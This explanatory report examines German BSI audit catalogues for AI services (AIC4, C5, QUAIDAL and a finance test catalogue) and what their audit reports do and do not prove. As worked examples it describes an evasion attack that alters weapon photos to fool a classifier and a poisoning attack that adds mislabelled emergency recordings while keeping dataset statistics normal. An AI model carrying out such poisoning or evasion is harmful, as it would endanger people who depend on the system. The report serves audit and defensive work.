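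Some criteria also refer to others. For instance, a provider that cannot accept the risk left after its countermeasures must go on to SR-07. One of the few fixed numbers in the criteria is that the provider must test its recovery procedures at least once a year, which an auditor can check from the dates of two tests. The criteria set no comparable figure for the share of attacks that a model must withstand.

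### Explainability and bias

EX-01 and EX-02 require the provider to analyse how much explanation its service needs and then take suitable measures. The analysis must consider what customers use the service for and how critical its decisions are. Any explanations must suit their recipients, because a developer looking for a fault needs more technical detail than a customer whose photo was rejected.

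A provider may conclude that its service needs little explanation. The BSI acknowledges that providers' decisions largely shape the content of these two criteria, so it expects the audit report to document the need for explanation, the measures taken and their limitations. The limitations deserve particular attention because the BSI now doubts explanations calculated after a decision. If a provider tests its explanations by asking users whether they find them plausible, good results show that users are satisfied but don't establish that the explanations accurately reflect the model.

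The provider must consider where bias could arise, measure it, reduce any that is intolerable and repeat the assessment regularly. It must also tell users about the limits of its corrections. The methods are mathematical. Cognigy mentions "adversarial debiasing", in which developers train a model so that a second model cannot predict from its results which group a person belongs to.

The BSI considers bias only where it affects information security, because it has no mandate to decide what is fair. Unequal error rates can be a security weakness regardless of whether they are fair. Suppose a face-recognition login wrongly accepts a stranger once in 100,000 attempts for most users but once in 1,000 attempts for users from one ethnic group. An attacker who targets accounts from that group is 100 times as likely to get in.

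A loan-scoring service may systematically give lower scores to people from certain districts without any break-in or leak of confidential data. The applicants may have a strong complaint, but AIC4 gives an auditor little basis for objecting.

A telephone bot that often misunderstands speakers of a dialect falls in between, because it is unfair to them and also works badly. Mock and colleagues describe the area's aim as protecting functionality as well as security, which would cover the bot, but the BSI's page mentions only information security. Even under the narrower reading, the provider could find the problem when it examines performance for different parts of the input space. A customer concerned about discrimination should therefore look at the performance results too, and will need another assessment for the ethical and legal questions.

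### A manipulated photograph

Suppose an online marketplace sends sellers' photographs to a cloud service that flags weapons. A seller slightly changes a picture of an illegal knife so that the classifier labels it "kitchenware". This is an evasion attack because the seller alters only the input. The table shows how the criteria apply to this attack, using the numbering inferred above. It omits SR-04, which covers testing the training process with manipulated data and so concerns poisoning.

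| Criterion | What it requires | What the provider decides | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-01 | Monitor threats and combine them into scenarios | Whether manipulated photos are among the scenarios | The list and its revisions |
| SR-02 | Assess the probability and impact of each threat | Both estimates | The estimates and the reasons given |
| SR-03 | Repeat the assessment regularly and when new threats appear | Which discoveries count as new threats | Dates and changes |
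| SR-05 | Test whether attacks can exploit weaknesses in the model | The attack, its strength and the acceptable result | The test plan, code, images and results |
| SR-06 | Introduce countermeasures and obtain the risk owner's acceptance | Which defences to use and how much risk to accept | The defences and the formal acceptance |
| SR-07 | Reduce the risk further if it is still unacceptable | Which additional measures to take | Records of the measures and their effect |
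| Monitoring of model requests (reliability) | Look for malicious inputs during operation | What triggers an alarm | Logs, alarms and follow-up |

A threat that is missing from the list in SR-01 may receive little attention later. Cognigy published seven categories of threat, rated by likelihood and impact, ranging from deliberate manipulation to natural disasters. It describes adversarial attacks as changes to the training data, which is poisoning, and lists no clear equivalent of the seller's altered photo. The published list only gives examples, so the auditors may have seen a longer one. But the case shows why an auditor should compare a provider's scenarios with an independent list of attacks, such as the BSI's short guide. SR-05 offers some protection against an omission, because it requires tests of the model's weaknesses in any case.

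The estimates in SR-02 depend on whose losses the provider counts. According to Mock and colleagues, AIC4 does not specify whether the effects of a risk concern the organisation itself or others. If the provider expects 100 missed weapons a year and refunds €2 for each error, its own expected loss is €200, which hardly justifies an expensive defence. If each illegal sale costs the marketplace €5,000 in fines and legal fees, the marketplace's expected loss is €500,000. The auditor may therefore find the provider's risk analysis complete and carefully reasoned even though it omits 99.96% of the combined loss.

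SR-05 brings the auditor closest to the model's behaviour. If a provider tests 1,000 manipulated photos of weapons and the classifier flags 600, the auditor can check the provider's count, inspect the altered images and ask whether a seller could have made them. But the auditor cannot tell from AIC4 whether 600 is enough. The auditor also learns little from this result about blurred or badly lit photos, because the tests focus on attacks. The provider has to cover such ordinary disturbances mainly through its performance requirements.

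After testing, the provider might retrain the model on manipulated photos or add a detector for unusual inputs. Under SR-06, the risk owner, the person responsible for the risk, must then formally accept that the countermeasures are suitable and the remaining risk is tolerable. This makes someone responsible for a known weakness, which the BSI's short guide did not do. But the risk owner acts for the provider, while under the BSI's rules the customer bears any residual risk of using the service. The person who accepts the risk of 400 missed weapons may therefore have much less to lose than the marketplace.

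AIC4 was the only document in the comparison by Mock and colleagues that explicitly required checks of user requests for malicious inputs. An auditor can easily confirm that such checks exist, but it is harder to judge how well they work. If a detector catches 90 of 100 manipulated photos in a day's million uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 10,089 alarms, of which fewer than one in 100 is genuine. An auditor who only confirms that the detector is switched on will miss that staff have no time to look at its alarms. The follow-up records matter more, because staff who do discover a manipulated photo have to document the incident and include it in new threat scenarios, so that the next assessment starts with a better list of threats.

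### Can a weak model pass?

Mock and colleagues found that the BSI, like the other bodies they studied, set no concrete metrics or target values and left organisations to define them. This supports the criticism that a provider may follow every step in such a catalogue and still offer a weak model.

Suppose two weapon-detection services undergo the same test with 1,000 manipulated photos. The first provider requires its model to find 50% of the weapons, and it finds 600. The second requires 90%, and its model finds 850. The first provider has met its target with a worse model, while the second has missed its target and must improve the model, justify the remaining risk or lower the target. An auditor who only compared each result with the provider's target would give the worse model a better verdict. The rules also give the second provider a reason to set a lower target next time.

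Criteria about process identify some bad services. A provider fails if it has never tested its model against attacks, does not know where its training data came from, or has nobody who accepts the remaining risk. Careless providers probably have worse models on average, so a failure is some evidence of a worse model. The criteria are much less useful for distinguishing between two careful providers, or for identifying one that sets a low standard and documents it thoroughly.

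A customer can also help set the targets used in an audit, because one AIC4 criterion covers whether the service meets contractually agreed performance requirements. If the marketplace's contract requires the service to find 90% of manipulated weapons in a specified test, the auditor can check the service against a limit that the provider did not choose alone. A large customer may be able to negotiate such a requirement, but a small company that accepts a cloud provider's standard terms cannot.

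A single limit would not suit everyone, because quality criteria depend heavily on the application, as Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They contrast a system that analyses job applications with one that checks the quality of car bodies. The same cloud service may sort holiday pictures for one customer and search for weapons on a marketplace for another. A limit strict enough for the weapons search would make sorting holiday pictures needlessly expensive.

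A single number would be wrong for this reason, but it doesn't follow that the provider should choose the number. The BSI could have set limits for particular groups of uses, or required providers to test all image classifiers with the same attack and publish the results, without setting a pass mark. Customers could then have compared services and decided for themselves what was good enough. A standard attack would need frequent updates, though, because providers could train their models to withstand that attack and neglect others.

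The BSI answers the objection by pointing to the information an audit report gives customers. For robustness, the provider must state what form of robustness the service ensures, to what extent, and with what limitations. The BSI warns that having a report does not by itself mean that robustness, data quality or the other properties are adequate for the customer's purpose. On this view, AIC4 works even when a weak model passes, because the customer can see the weakness and choose another service.

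That reply is convincing only if the details are specific enough. The marketplace could use a statement that the model found 600 of 1,000 weapons after a white-box attack had changed each colour value by at most eight of 255 levels, but not a statement that the model "withstands common attacks". It would also need someone who understands the detailed statement and recognises that eight levels may be too few, since a seller doesn't mind a slightly grainy photo. The companies that most need an auditor's help often lack such a specialist.

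The BSI admits that the auditability of robustness and explainability is an open question, and this is a better defence of AIC4 than the appeal to transparency. The research available in 2021 could not support a sound general limit for attacks, and a made-up figure would have given customers false confidence. AIC4 instead relies heavily on risk management and traceability, which scored well in the 2022 whitepaper.

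The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists AIC4 and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, among the frameworks closest to its own catalogue of AI controls. A management-system standard governs how an organisation runs its work, but good management does not guarantee that the organisation's classifiers perform well.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, covers data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. It is supposed to go further than AIC4 by providing objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves a security goal. For the weapon detector, such a criterion would have to establish whether finding 600 of 1,000 manipulated weapons is adequate. AIC4 leaves that decision to the provider's risk owner and then to the customer.

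## How an AIC4 audit works and what its report shows

AIC4 leaves many decisions to the provider, and customers can find those decisions in the audit report. An AIC4 audit follows the pattern of a C5 audit, which the BSI set out in detail in C5:2020. An outside audit saves the provider from answering every customer separately, and in the BSI's view it also makes providers easier to compare.

The auditors are public accountants (Wirtschaftsprüfer), who are better known for checking companies' annual accounts. The BSI gave them this job partly because most cloud services operate across borders, which makes them hard for a single national authority to examine.

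### The provider describes its system

In the usual form of the audit, the provider first writes a system description. It covers the service, its technical components, where data are stored, the criteria that apply, and the provider's controls. A control is a measure that makes an unwanted event less likely or detects it, such as a rule that nobody may release a new model until a colleague has checked its test results.

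The provider's management then states in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The auditor checks this statement for material errors, including missing facts that matter to customers and misleading generalisations. For example, "We regularly test our model against attacks" would be misleading if the provider had tested it only once. A provider without a good enough description can choose a direct audit, in which the auditor collects the facts through interviews and documents.

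If the provider considers a criterion inapplicable, it must explain why, and the auditor decides whether the criterion applies. This matters for AIC4 because many of its requirements are conditional.

The provider also chooses how the audit treats subcontractors. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractors' controls, while under the carve-out method, the auditor examines only how the provider monitors its subcontractors. If a chatbot company builds on another firm's pre-trained model and uses the carve-out method, its report might contain little about how that firm protected its training data. The customer would have to ask for a separate report on that firm.

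### What the auditor can promise

The audit follows ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of matters other than financial statements, or a national equivalent. The standard has two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, and the BSI requires reasonable assurance, the higher level. Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, because auditors usually examine samples.

Suppose a provider retrained its model 100 times in a year and skipped the required attack test five times. An auditor who picks 25 of the 100 retrainings at random has a 23% chance of missing all five:

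(75 × 74 × 73 × 72 × 71) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.23.

The auditor would probably notice if the provider skipped the test half the time, but could easily miss an occasional skipped test. Even a clean result shows only that the provider ran the tests, not that the tests were hard enough.

### One date or a whole period

A type 1 audit checks whether suitable controls are in place on a particular date. A type 2 audit also checks whether they worked throughout a period. For the rule about releasing models, a type 1 auditor would check that the rule exists and that the provider has put it into practice. A type 2 auditor would also select releases from the period and look for the colleague's approval of each one.

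centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) is an example of the first kind. The accounting firm ADVANTA confirmed in a report dated 12 June 2026 that the German provider's managed cloud met the C5:2020 criteria. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025) is a type 2 example. It concerns the Warsaw company CloudFerro, which rents out computing infrastructure, and covers the period from 8 June 2023 to 7 June 2024. A customer who reads it later learns nothing about changes made after that period.

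The BSI considers a type 2 audit necessary for a meaningful judgement and accepts type 1 only for a service's first audit. Cognigy describes the same sequence for AIC4, in which auditors first examine the service's design and implementation, then return a few months later to test whether the processes work. A type 2 audit is especially useful for machine learning because a provider may replace its model several times a year, and a type 1 auditor sees only how the provider handles models at the time of the audit.

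A type 2 description must also include significant incidents in which the provider broke its availability commitments, outsiders gained access to customers' data, or stored data were damaged and the safeguards failed. An evasion attack may involve none of these. If sellers spent a year getting pictures of weapons past a marketplace's image classifier, the service would stay online and the stored photographs would be undamaged. C5's list alone would not require the provider to report these attacks, so a customer should look for them under AIC4's own criteria on incidents.

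Before the audit, the provider and the auditing firm usually carry out a readiness check. Cognigy explains that this helps avoid discovering risks only during the audit, when they could lead to an "exception", a clear note of the risk in the report. Customers benefit if the provider fixes the faults. But a type 1 report issued soon afterwards describes a service that has just prepared for inspection, which is another reason to wait for a type 2 report.

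### How auditors treat deviations

A deviation occurs when a control is missing or does not work as it should. An auditor might find, for example, that two of 25 retrained models went into use without the required attack test. The auditor then asks management for the cause, considers how the provider dealt with the problem, and checks whether the provider's own monitoring had found similar cases. The auditor also looks for another control that makes up for the failure, such as software that tests every model overnight and withdraws any that fail.

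If that second control reduces the risk enough, the auditor can still conclude that the provider meets the criterion, and the overall opinion remains unqualified, or "unrestricted", as centron puts it. The auditor may therefore have found deviations even when the opinion is unqualified, and a customer who reads only the first pages may miss them.

The provider must add when it discovered the deviation (if it did so itself), whether an earlier report mentioned it, and when it expects to fix it. The auditor does not check this information, so a promised fix remains unconfirmed until the next audit. A deviation that appears in two successive reports deserves more concern than a new one.

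### What the customer receives

A C5 report on a provider's statement has up to five parts. An AIC4 audit along the same lines would give the customer the following information.

| Part | Contents | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Scope, catalogue version, responsibilities, opinion and terms of the engagement | The exact service, the date or period, any qualification of the opinion, and limits on the auditor's liability |
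| Management's statement | Confirmation that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable | Whether it also covers the controls' effectiveness, as type 2 requires |
| System description | Service, components, controls, subcontractors and customers' duties | Who supplied the model, and what the customer must do |
| Criteria and results | Controls, the auditor's tests and the result of each | Deviations and how the auditor tested each control |
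| Other information (optional) | Further remarks from the provider | Claims that the auditor's opinion does not cover |

The auditor's report must also confirm that the team is qualified. For C5, the auditors who supervise and review the work need either three years of IT audit experience or a professional certificate in IT auditing, risk management, information security or cloud security. None of the accepted certificates is specific to machine learning. Chapter 4 of AIC4 has its own recommendations for auditors. A customer should ask who on the team understood the attack tests, because a specialist in access rights may not notice that a provider chose a weak attack.

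### Why the C5 report is needed too

C5:2020 has 121 criteria in 17 areas, including staff, buildings, encryption, access rights and emergency planning. The basic criteria set the minimum for information with normal protection needs, and additional criteria are for customers who need more protection. HKKG examined CloudFerro only against the basic criteria, so a hospital with sensitive records would have to ask for more evidence.

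AIC4 leaves these subjects largely to C5, so a customer usually needs both reports. The BSI would in principle accept a comparable cloud catalogue in place of C5, but the auditing firm KPMG says an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation. A Deutsche Telekom product manager, quoted in T Cloud Public's *Trustworthy chatbots for customer dialog*, said that auditors can examine only services hosted on C5-compliant infrastructure.

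The customer should check which company and which service the C5 report covers. Telekom's chatbots run on its T Cloud Public, which complies with C5. A report on such infrastructure can show that the data centre is secure, but not who may change the dialogues or download the customers' conversations in the chatbot software. To show that, a C5 audit has to cover the software too. The customer should also check the reports' dates, since a recent AIC4 report is of limited help if the C5 report beside it is three years old.

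### What the BSI does and what it leaves to the customer

The BSI writes the AIC4 criteria but does not choose the auditors, receive or check their reports, or issue a certificate. Nobody has to tell it that an audit has taken place. But it wants the criteria to contribute to future European certification schemes.

Companies often blur these roles. T Cloud Public writes that "the BSI report" confirms the security of its chatbots, although PwC carried out the audit. KPMG offers help with "AIC4 certification". Either phrase could lead a buyer to think that a federal authority had approved the product.

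The auditor works for the provider and has no duty to advise the customer separately. The BSI therefore recommends that customers request both reports at the start and then regularly, for example once a year, and analyse them in detail. A report's value depends on the intended use, the auditor's qualifications and independence, and the report's completeness. The system description also lists the customer's own duties. For instance, a company that rents a chatbot platform may have to manage its employees' access rights itself.

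Suppose a health insurer wants to rent a service that reads the amounts on photographed invoices. In the service's AIC4 report, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion but notes as a limitation that the provider tested manipulated images only of printed invoices. In these tests, four of 200 manipulated images (2%) made the model read a wrong amount.

The insurer receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 3,000 are handwritten. It cannot apply the 2% figure to those because nobody tested handwritten invoices. The auditor confirmed only that the provider met the criteria and disclosed the limitation, so the insurer cannot tell from the opinion whether the service can read manipulated handwriting.

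The insurer could ask for another test before signing the contract, or have employees check every handwritten invoice that the service reads as more than €200. If that applies to one in ten, employees have to check 300 invoices a month. A fraudster could still get up to €200 per invoice, and the insurer has to decide whether to accept that risk. Another insurer that accepts only printed invoices can ignore the limitation.

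### Who has used AIC4

Public examples of AIC4 audits are hard to find. Cognigy announced that its chatbot platform had passed one, and Deutsche Telekom had PwC audit a service based on the same platform. Telekom described its service as one of the first in Germany to be audited this way and planned to repeat the audit regularly. Both companies announced the results on their web pages but did not reproduce the reports there, so outsiders cannot look up any deviations or limitations.

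In May 2021, Cognigy reported large demand for AIC4 audits from start-ups and big telecommunications companies. It was advertising its own audit at the time, and the BSI cannot confirm the demand because nobody reports audits to it. Some providers may also show their reports only to customers. The small number of public examples is therefore weak evidence of how many audits have been done, but buyers still have few reports to compare.

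C5 is much more widespread than AIC4. Amazon's cloud division AWS alone had 183 services in the scope of its 2025 type 2 report. Legal requirements partly explain the difference. *C5:2025 Community Draft and Major Changes* (Dethlefs and Nelms, 2025) explains that many companies that process German health data need a C5 attestation under section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code. AIC4 is voluntary, so providers will pay for a second audit only if they expect enough benefit from it. The cost of C5 is already a problem for smaller companies, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*.

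### The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison

A provider might also use AIC4 to prepare for other frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance has compared AIC4 with the 247 controls in its own AI Controls Matrix. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports no gap for 210 controls (85%), a partial gap for 34 and a full gap for three. AIC4 was the closest match of the five frameworks compared. ISO/IEC 42001 had no gap for 145 controls, and the AI Act had no gap for 50.

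The comparison maps the Alliance's controls to equivalents in AIC4, so a "gap" is a place where the Alliance's matrix goes further. The figures support Bregkou's conclusion that an organisation that already meets AIC4 needs little extra work to adopt the matrix. They do not show how many AIC4 criteria an organisation that started with the matrix would meet.

The close match is less surprising because the BSI used the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix as one of the sources for C5, and the AI matrix contains all the controls in a newer version of that matrix. The comparison presumably counts C5's criteria as well as AIC4's, since AIC4 has only 39 criteria and none of them cover the physical security of buildings.

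The overall result of 85% may therefore not reflect differences in the part that concerns AI. Only 13 of the 247 controls belong to the matrix's domain for model security, which covers threats such as model poisoning and prompt injection. The comparison found 37 full or partial gaps, so AIC4 could have a gap for all 13 of these controls and still reach 85%. Bregkou does not break down the AIC4 result by domain.

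The Cloud Security Alliance made the comparison itself and has an interest in its matrix, which is the basis for its programme of self-assessments and third-party certification. However, according to its *AICM mapping to BSI AI C4 Catalog*, the Alliance invited outside comments on an earlier version until 24 March 2025 to check that the mapping was correct and complete.

### An unchanged AIC4 and a new C5

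The BSI has left AIC4 unchanged while international work on criteria and test methods continues, because it intended the catalogue partly as a contribution to that work. A new German version might soon conflict with an international standard, in which case providers would have to adapt twice.

The decision also has a drawback, because auditing firms may adapt the 2021 criteria to federated learning and reinforcement learning in different ways until a revision or replacement arrives. On its AIC4 web page, the BSI still promises to deal with both methods in a future revision.

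The BSI published an updated version of C5, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026, with 168 criteria in the same number of areas as before. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) lists new subjects including software containers, the supply chain, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing them. The new version also incorporates requirements from the planned European certification scheme for cloud services.

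For auditors, the main change in C5:2026 is that the BSI has divided the criteria into numbered sub-criteria, whereas a single C5:2020 criterion could run to several paragraphs and require several controls. In its article on the new version, KPMG expects reports to show in more detail which requirements the provider met and how, what happened to deviations, and how subcontractors were involved. This should make reports easier to compare but will also mean more work for providers and auditors.

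The new version becomes mandatory on 1 June 2027, but providers may use it earlier. KPMG takes this date to refer to the period being audited, while Digital Policy Alert takes it to refer to the start of the audit engagement. A provider whose auditor starts work in July 2027 and examines the previous year should settle in advance which version applies.

Dethlefs and Nelms report that the 2025 draft let cloud providers use AI tools if they documented them, but did not let the tools replace experts in judging how serious a vulnerability was or how to deal with it. Rödl & Partner (2025) also listed the use of AI among the draft's new subjects. Neither Digital Policy Alert nor KPMG mentions AI among the main changes in the final version.

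The draft's rule covers AI that helps a provider's staff protect the cloud. It would prevent a provider from letting a chatbot alone decide which security flaws to ignore, but would not require anyone to test whether a rented image classifier withstands manipulated photographs. Customers who want evidence of that will still need an AIC4 report or a comparable assessment.

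## Measuring the quality of training data: QUAIDAL

AIC4 requires cloud providers to ensure that their data suit the task, but largely lets them decide how to measure this. In July 2025 the BSI published a draft catalogue that deals only with this problem, called QUAIDAL (Quality Criteria for AI Training Data in the AI Life Cycle). It breaks down ten general criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, into 143 metrics and methods, heise online reported. The catalogue covers collecting and cleaning data, detecting and reducing bias, data protection, governance and audits.

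### The rules behind the catalogue

Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. An early draft of the Act required datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal for documenting AI systems, pointed out that it was often unclear what this meant in practice.

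The final text is milder, requiring data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers can meet this requirement, even though hardly any large dataset is free of errors. However, someone now has to decide what counts as sufficiently representative.

Providers must also document how they collected and prepared their data, and check it for biases and gaps, according to a summary by the electrical engineering association VDE. According to ADVISORI's *AI-Ready Data*, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. The consultancy still advises companies to start recording the origin and processing of their data now, because they can't reconstruct missing records later.

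The BSI said in its announcement, republished by the industry network Silicon Saxony, that it wanted to turn the Act's abstract requirements into concrete steps, mainly for providers of high-risk systems. It was also concerned about security, because weaknesses in training data can give attackers a way into systems for driving, finance or medical diagnosis. QUAIDAL is a guide, and following it does not prove that a provider complies with the Act.

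Data protection law complicates the task. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of practitioners' difficulties with data quality, compares the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Both require accurate data, but the AI Act favours complete data, to avoid biased results, while the GDPR allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for a given purpose. A team that wants to check whether its data represent every group may first have to justify recording each person's group.

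### Four levels

QUAIDAL starts with abstract criteria and ends with ways of checking them. The right-hand column of the table illustrates this for a company that trains a system to sort emergency calls by urgency. The examples in that column are not taken from the catalogue.

| Level | What it contains | Illustration for representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A general quality of the data | The data represent the people whose calls the system will sort |
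| Building block | A concrete component of that quality | The distribution of callers across age groups |
| Measure | Something the team does | Record age groups, compare them with the target population, and collect more calls from groups with too few |
| Metric or method | A way to check the result | The distance between the two distributions |

The illustration follows the BSI's advice on representativeness. According to heise online, the BSI advises developers to record as many relevant characteristics of the target population as possible, weight subgroups deliberately, collect enough data to cover rare combinations, and find and reduce systematic imbalances.

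"Criterion" has a looser meaning in QUAIDAL than in AIC4. Representativeness, for example, is a matter of degree, so an auditor cannot record a pass or a fail until someone adds a requirement. The lower levels help by linking the general term to things people can do and count. They also help an auditor who starts from the figures to see why the team measured them.

The BSI also released the draft in two machine-readable repositories on GitHub. A team could load the entries into its own tools, attach each result to the criterion it supports, and repeat the measurements whenever the dataset changes. The catalogue is modular, so teams select the measures that suit their project, and an auditor should ask which ones they left out and why.

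### A distance between two populations

Total variation distance is a simple way to compare the make-up of a dataset with that of a population. Let p be a group's share of the population and q its share of the training set. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ × Σ |p − q|.

It is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the two have no group in common. Suppose the emergency-call data look like this:

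| Age group | Target population | Training set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| 50 to 69 | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| 70 and over | 20% | 5% | −15 points |

The distance is

½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20.

To match the population, the company would have to replace a fifth of its records. With 1,000 calls, it would replace 200 from people under 50 with 50 from the middle group and 150 from the oldest. It would need 400 new calls if it could only add them, or have to delete 750 if it could only remove them.

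Weighting the existing calls is cheaper. If the company weights each call by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data, the weighted distance falls to zero. But the company still has only 50 calls from people aged 70 and over, and each now counts 5.6 times as much as a call from someone under 50. A wrong label in the oldest group therefore does more damage than before.

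The calculation improves on the word "representative" alone because two auditors who use the same data, groups and target population will get the same figure. Auditors who get different figures can look for the reason in those three choices. They can also check whether a new version of the dataset is closer to the target population.

### What a tester can conclude without a limit

A tester who finds a distance of 0.20 and has no limit to compare it with can at least check whether chance explains it. A random sample of 1,000 people from this population would typically have a distance of about 0.02, so something in how the company collected its calls must have favoured younger people. With only 20 calls, the typical distance would be about 0.12, and 0.20 would be much less surprising.

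The tester can also compare the result with a target the company set beforehand. Without one, the tester can report the imbalance and its likely cause, but not a pass or a fail.

The company could set a limit based on the system's errors. For example, it could train four versions of the system on the same number of calls, varying the share from older callers, and measure how many urgent calls from older people each version misses.

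| Share of callers aged 70 and over in training | Urgent calls missed in that group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 15% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% |

These results would support a minimum share of 15%, because a larger share brings no further gain. An auditor could check the experiment, but would have nothing to check if the company picked a limit of 0.10 because it is a round number. The test data must also include enough urgent calls from older people. With only 20, each missed call changes the result by five percentage points, so the company cannot tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 7%. The experiment also does not settle whether missing 5% of urgent calls is acceptable.

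Practitioners' views support limits of this kind over a universal one. Those interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) judged data by whether it supported a specific claim about an AI system. For example, the claim "The system recognises urgent calls from older people" needs different evidence from a claim about callers with a foreign accent.

### How one figure can mislead

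A limit on total distance would be a poor substitute for minimum shares. A dataset with half its calls from people under 50, half from the middle group and none from the oldest has the same distance as the company's dataset, 0.20, even though the company's includes some older callers.

The distance also depends on how the company groups people by age. It falls from 0.20 to 0.15 if the company merges everyone under 70 into one group, and to 0.05 if the company compares people aged 50 to 69 with everyone else. The calls are the same each time, so the auditor should insist that the company fix the groups before measuring.

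Copying records also improves the result. If the company adds three copies of each call from the oldest group, the distance falls to about 0.11, although the system has no new voices or emergencies to learn from. ADVISORI warns that a model treats duplicates as more frequent events. A separate check for duplicates would find the copies, which is a good reason to measure several qualities of the data.

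A greater distance is sometimes better. Suppose one caller in 1,000 has a rare speech disorder. A perfectly representative set of 10,000 calls would contain ten such callers, probably too few to learn from. If the company raises their number to 500 and keeps the total the same, the system is more likely to understand callers with the disorder. But their share of the data is then 5% instead of 0.1%, which increases the distance from 0 to 0.049. The BSI's advice to cover rare combinations can conflict with a strict limit on this distance.

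An average can hide gaps in completeness too. If 20 of the 1,000 records lack a note of the caller's symptoms, the dataset is 98% complete. But if all 20 belong to the 50 oldest callers, only 60% of that group's records are complete. ADVISORI recommends checking whether missing values follow a pattern, because a model trained on such data learns from a distorted picture of reality.

### Choosing the population

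The example has so far assumed that the right comparison is with the general population. Older people may call for help more often, however. If 25% of emergency callers are under 50, 30% are between 50 and 69, and 45% are 70 or over, the distance for the same training set is

½ × (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.40) = 0.45.

The callers are the better choice, because the system will sort only their calls. Article 10 also requires providers to take into account the setting where they intend the system to be used. A town with many retirement homes may need a different comparison from a university town, and a company that sells to both must decide whether one dataset can serve them. Past calls may also be an imperfect guide to future ones if, for example, people who speak little German used to avoid calling.

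Checking one characteristic at a time can miss gaps in the data. Suppose half the callers are women, half live in the countryside, and all four combinations are equally common. A dataset of half urban women and half rural men matches both shares exactly, so the distance for each characteristic is 0. The distance for the combinations is 0.5, because the dataset contains no calls from rural women or urban men.

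Recording more characteristics makes such gaps easier to find, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten characteristics with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, so even 100,000 calls would average fewer than two per combination. The company has to choose the combinations that matter, preferably with help from people who answer emergency calls.

According to *Glossar zur Datenqualität*, a German glossary on data quality, software can measure some aspects of quality, but only specialists can assess others. A program can count the calls labelled "urgent", but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether a call about mild chest pain should have that label.

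### Poisoned data with normal statistics

An attacker who knows which characteristics the company measures can leave them unchanged. In a poisoning attack on the emergency-call system, the attacker might add 20 recordings of real emergencies with a faint background tone and the label "not urgent". If 14 come from people under 50, five from the middle group and one from the oldest, the age shares remain 70%, 25% and 5%. The distance is still 0.20, but the system may learn to treat any call with the tone as not urgent.

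Other checks might catch a careless attacker. Twenty copies of the same recording would show up as duplicates, and a doctor reviewing a sample of labels might notice a heart attack marked "not urgent". But a random sample of 50 from the 1,020 records has only about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20, and the doctor would also have to realise that a single wrong label was more than a mistake.

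Records of origin and access show who supplied each recording and who could change its label, so the company can investigate a suspicious group of entries even when their statistics look normal. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* lists authenticity, traceability and representativeness among the properties for which organisations need evidence. Even good records, however, don't expose an attacker who is a trusted supplier.

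### The draft and its possible users

The BSI invited outsiders to suggest building blocks, measures and metrics, and planned an English version of the mainly German draft. On 24 July 2025 it added a white paper on bias for developers, providers and operators, which the blog datenschutz notizen summarised. The QUAIDAL announcement and heise online's report describe the catalogue's contents and intended users. Both were published before it had been used in audits, so they don't show how much work the 143 metrics and methods involve or whether different auditors would choose the same ones.

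Companies that train their own models can use the catalogue most easily, but a company that buys a finished model could use it to decide which figures to request from the supplier. If the buyer connects the model to its own documents, it also has to check those, because an outdated collection can cause wrong answers, as ADVISORI points out.

Providers can also consult a DIN standard on data quality for analytics and machine learning, which has a chapter on quality characteristics and how to measure them. A European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, has been in preparation since September 2024. According to DIN's project description, it will define metrics and a methodology for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and will apply to training, validation and test data. The description does not mention limit values. If the European Commission recognises the standard under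 the AI Act, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following QUAIDAL cannot give them this presumption.

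## Test catalogues for the financial sector and the federal administration

QUAIDAL helps companies measure their training data, but an auditor also has to examine the finished system and the people who use it. In 2025 the BSI published two voluntary catalogues with this wider scope, one for banks and insurers and one for federal authorities. The finance catalogue gives auditors far more help with testing.

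### The finance catalogue

The BSI invited bids for the work in October 2023, under the project name AICRIV-Finanz. In its tender notice, *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), the agency asked for criteria and test methods, a trial on suitable use cases, and an account of the remaining open problems. It allowed 22 months for the project. Bidders had to show recent projects on the security of AI systems and on AI in finance.

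The *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* appeared on 2 June 2025. The BSI explains that it is in English because banks and insurers throughout the EU may want to use it. It contains almost 100 criteria, compared with 39 in AIC4. According to d-fine, each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools, and references to laws and standards. An accompanying study describes how the criteria were developed and validated, drawing on real use cases from the sector, and how to apply them from development to live operation.

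The consultancy iason lists the ten areas in a summary from June 2025. The last column below is a rough guide to the evidence an auditor would need for each area.

| Area | Subjects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI security and robustness | Evasion, backdoors, model theft, unusual cases, AI incidents | Technical tests |
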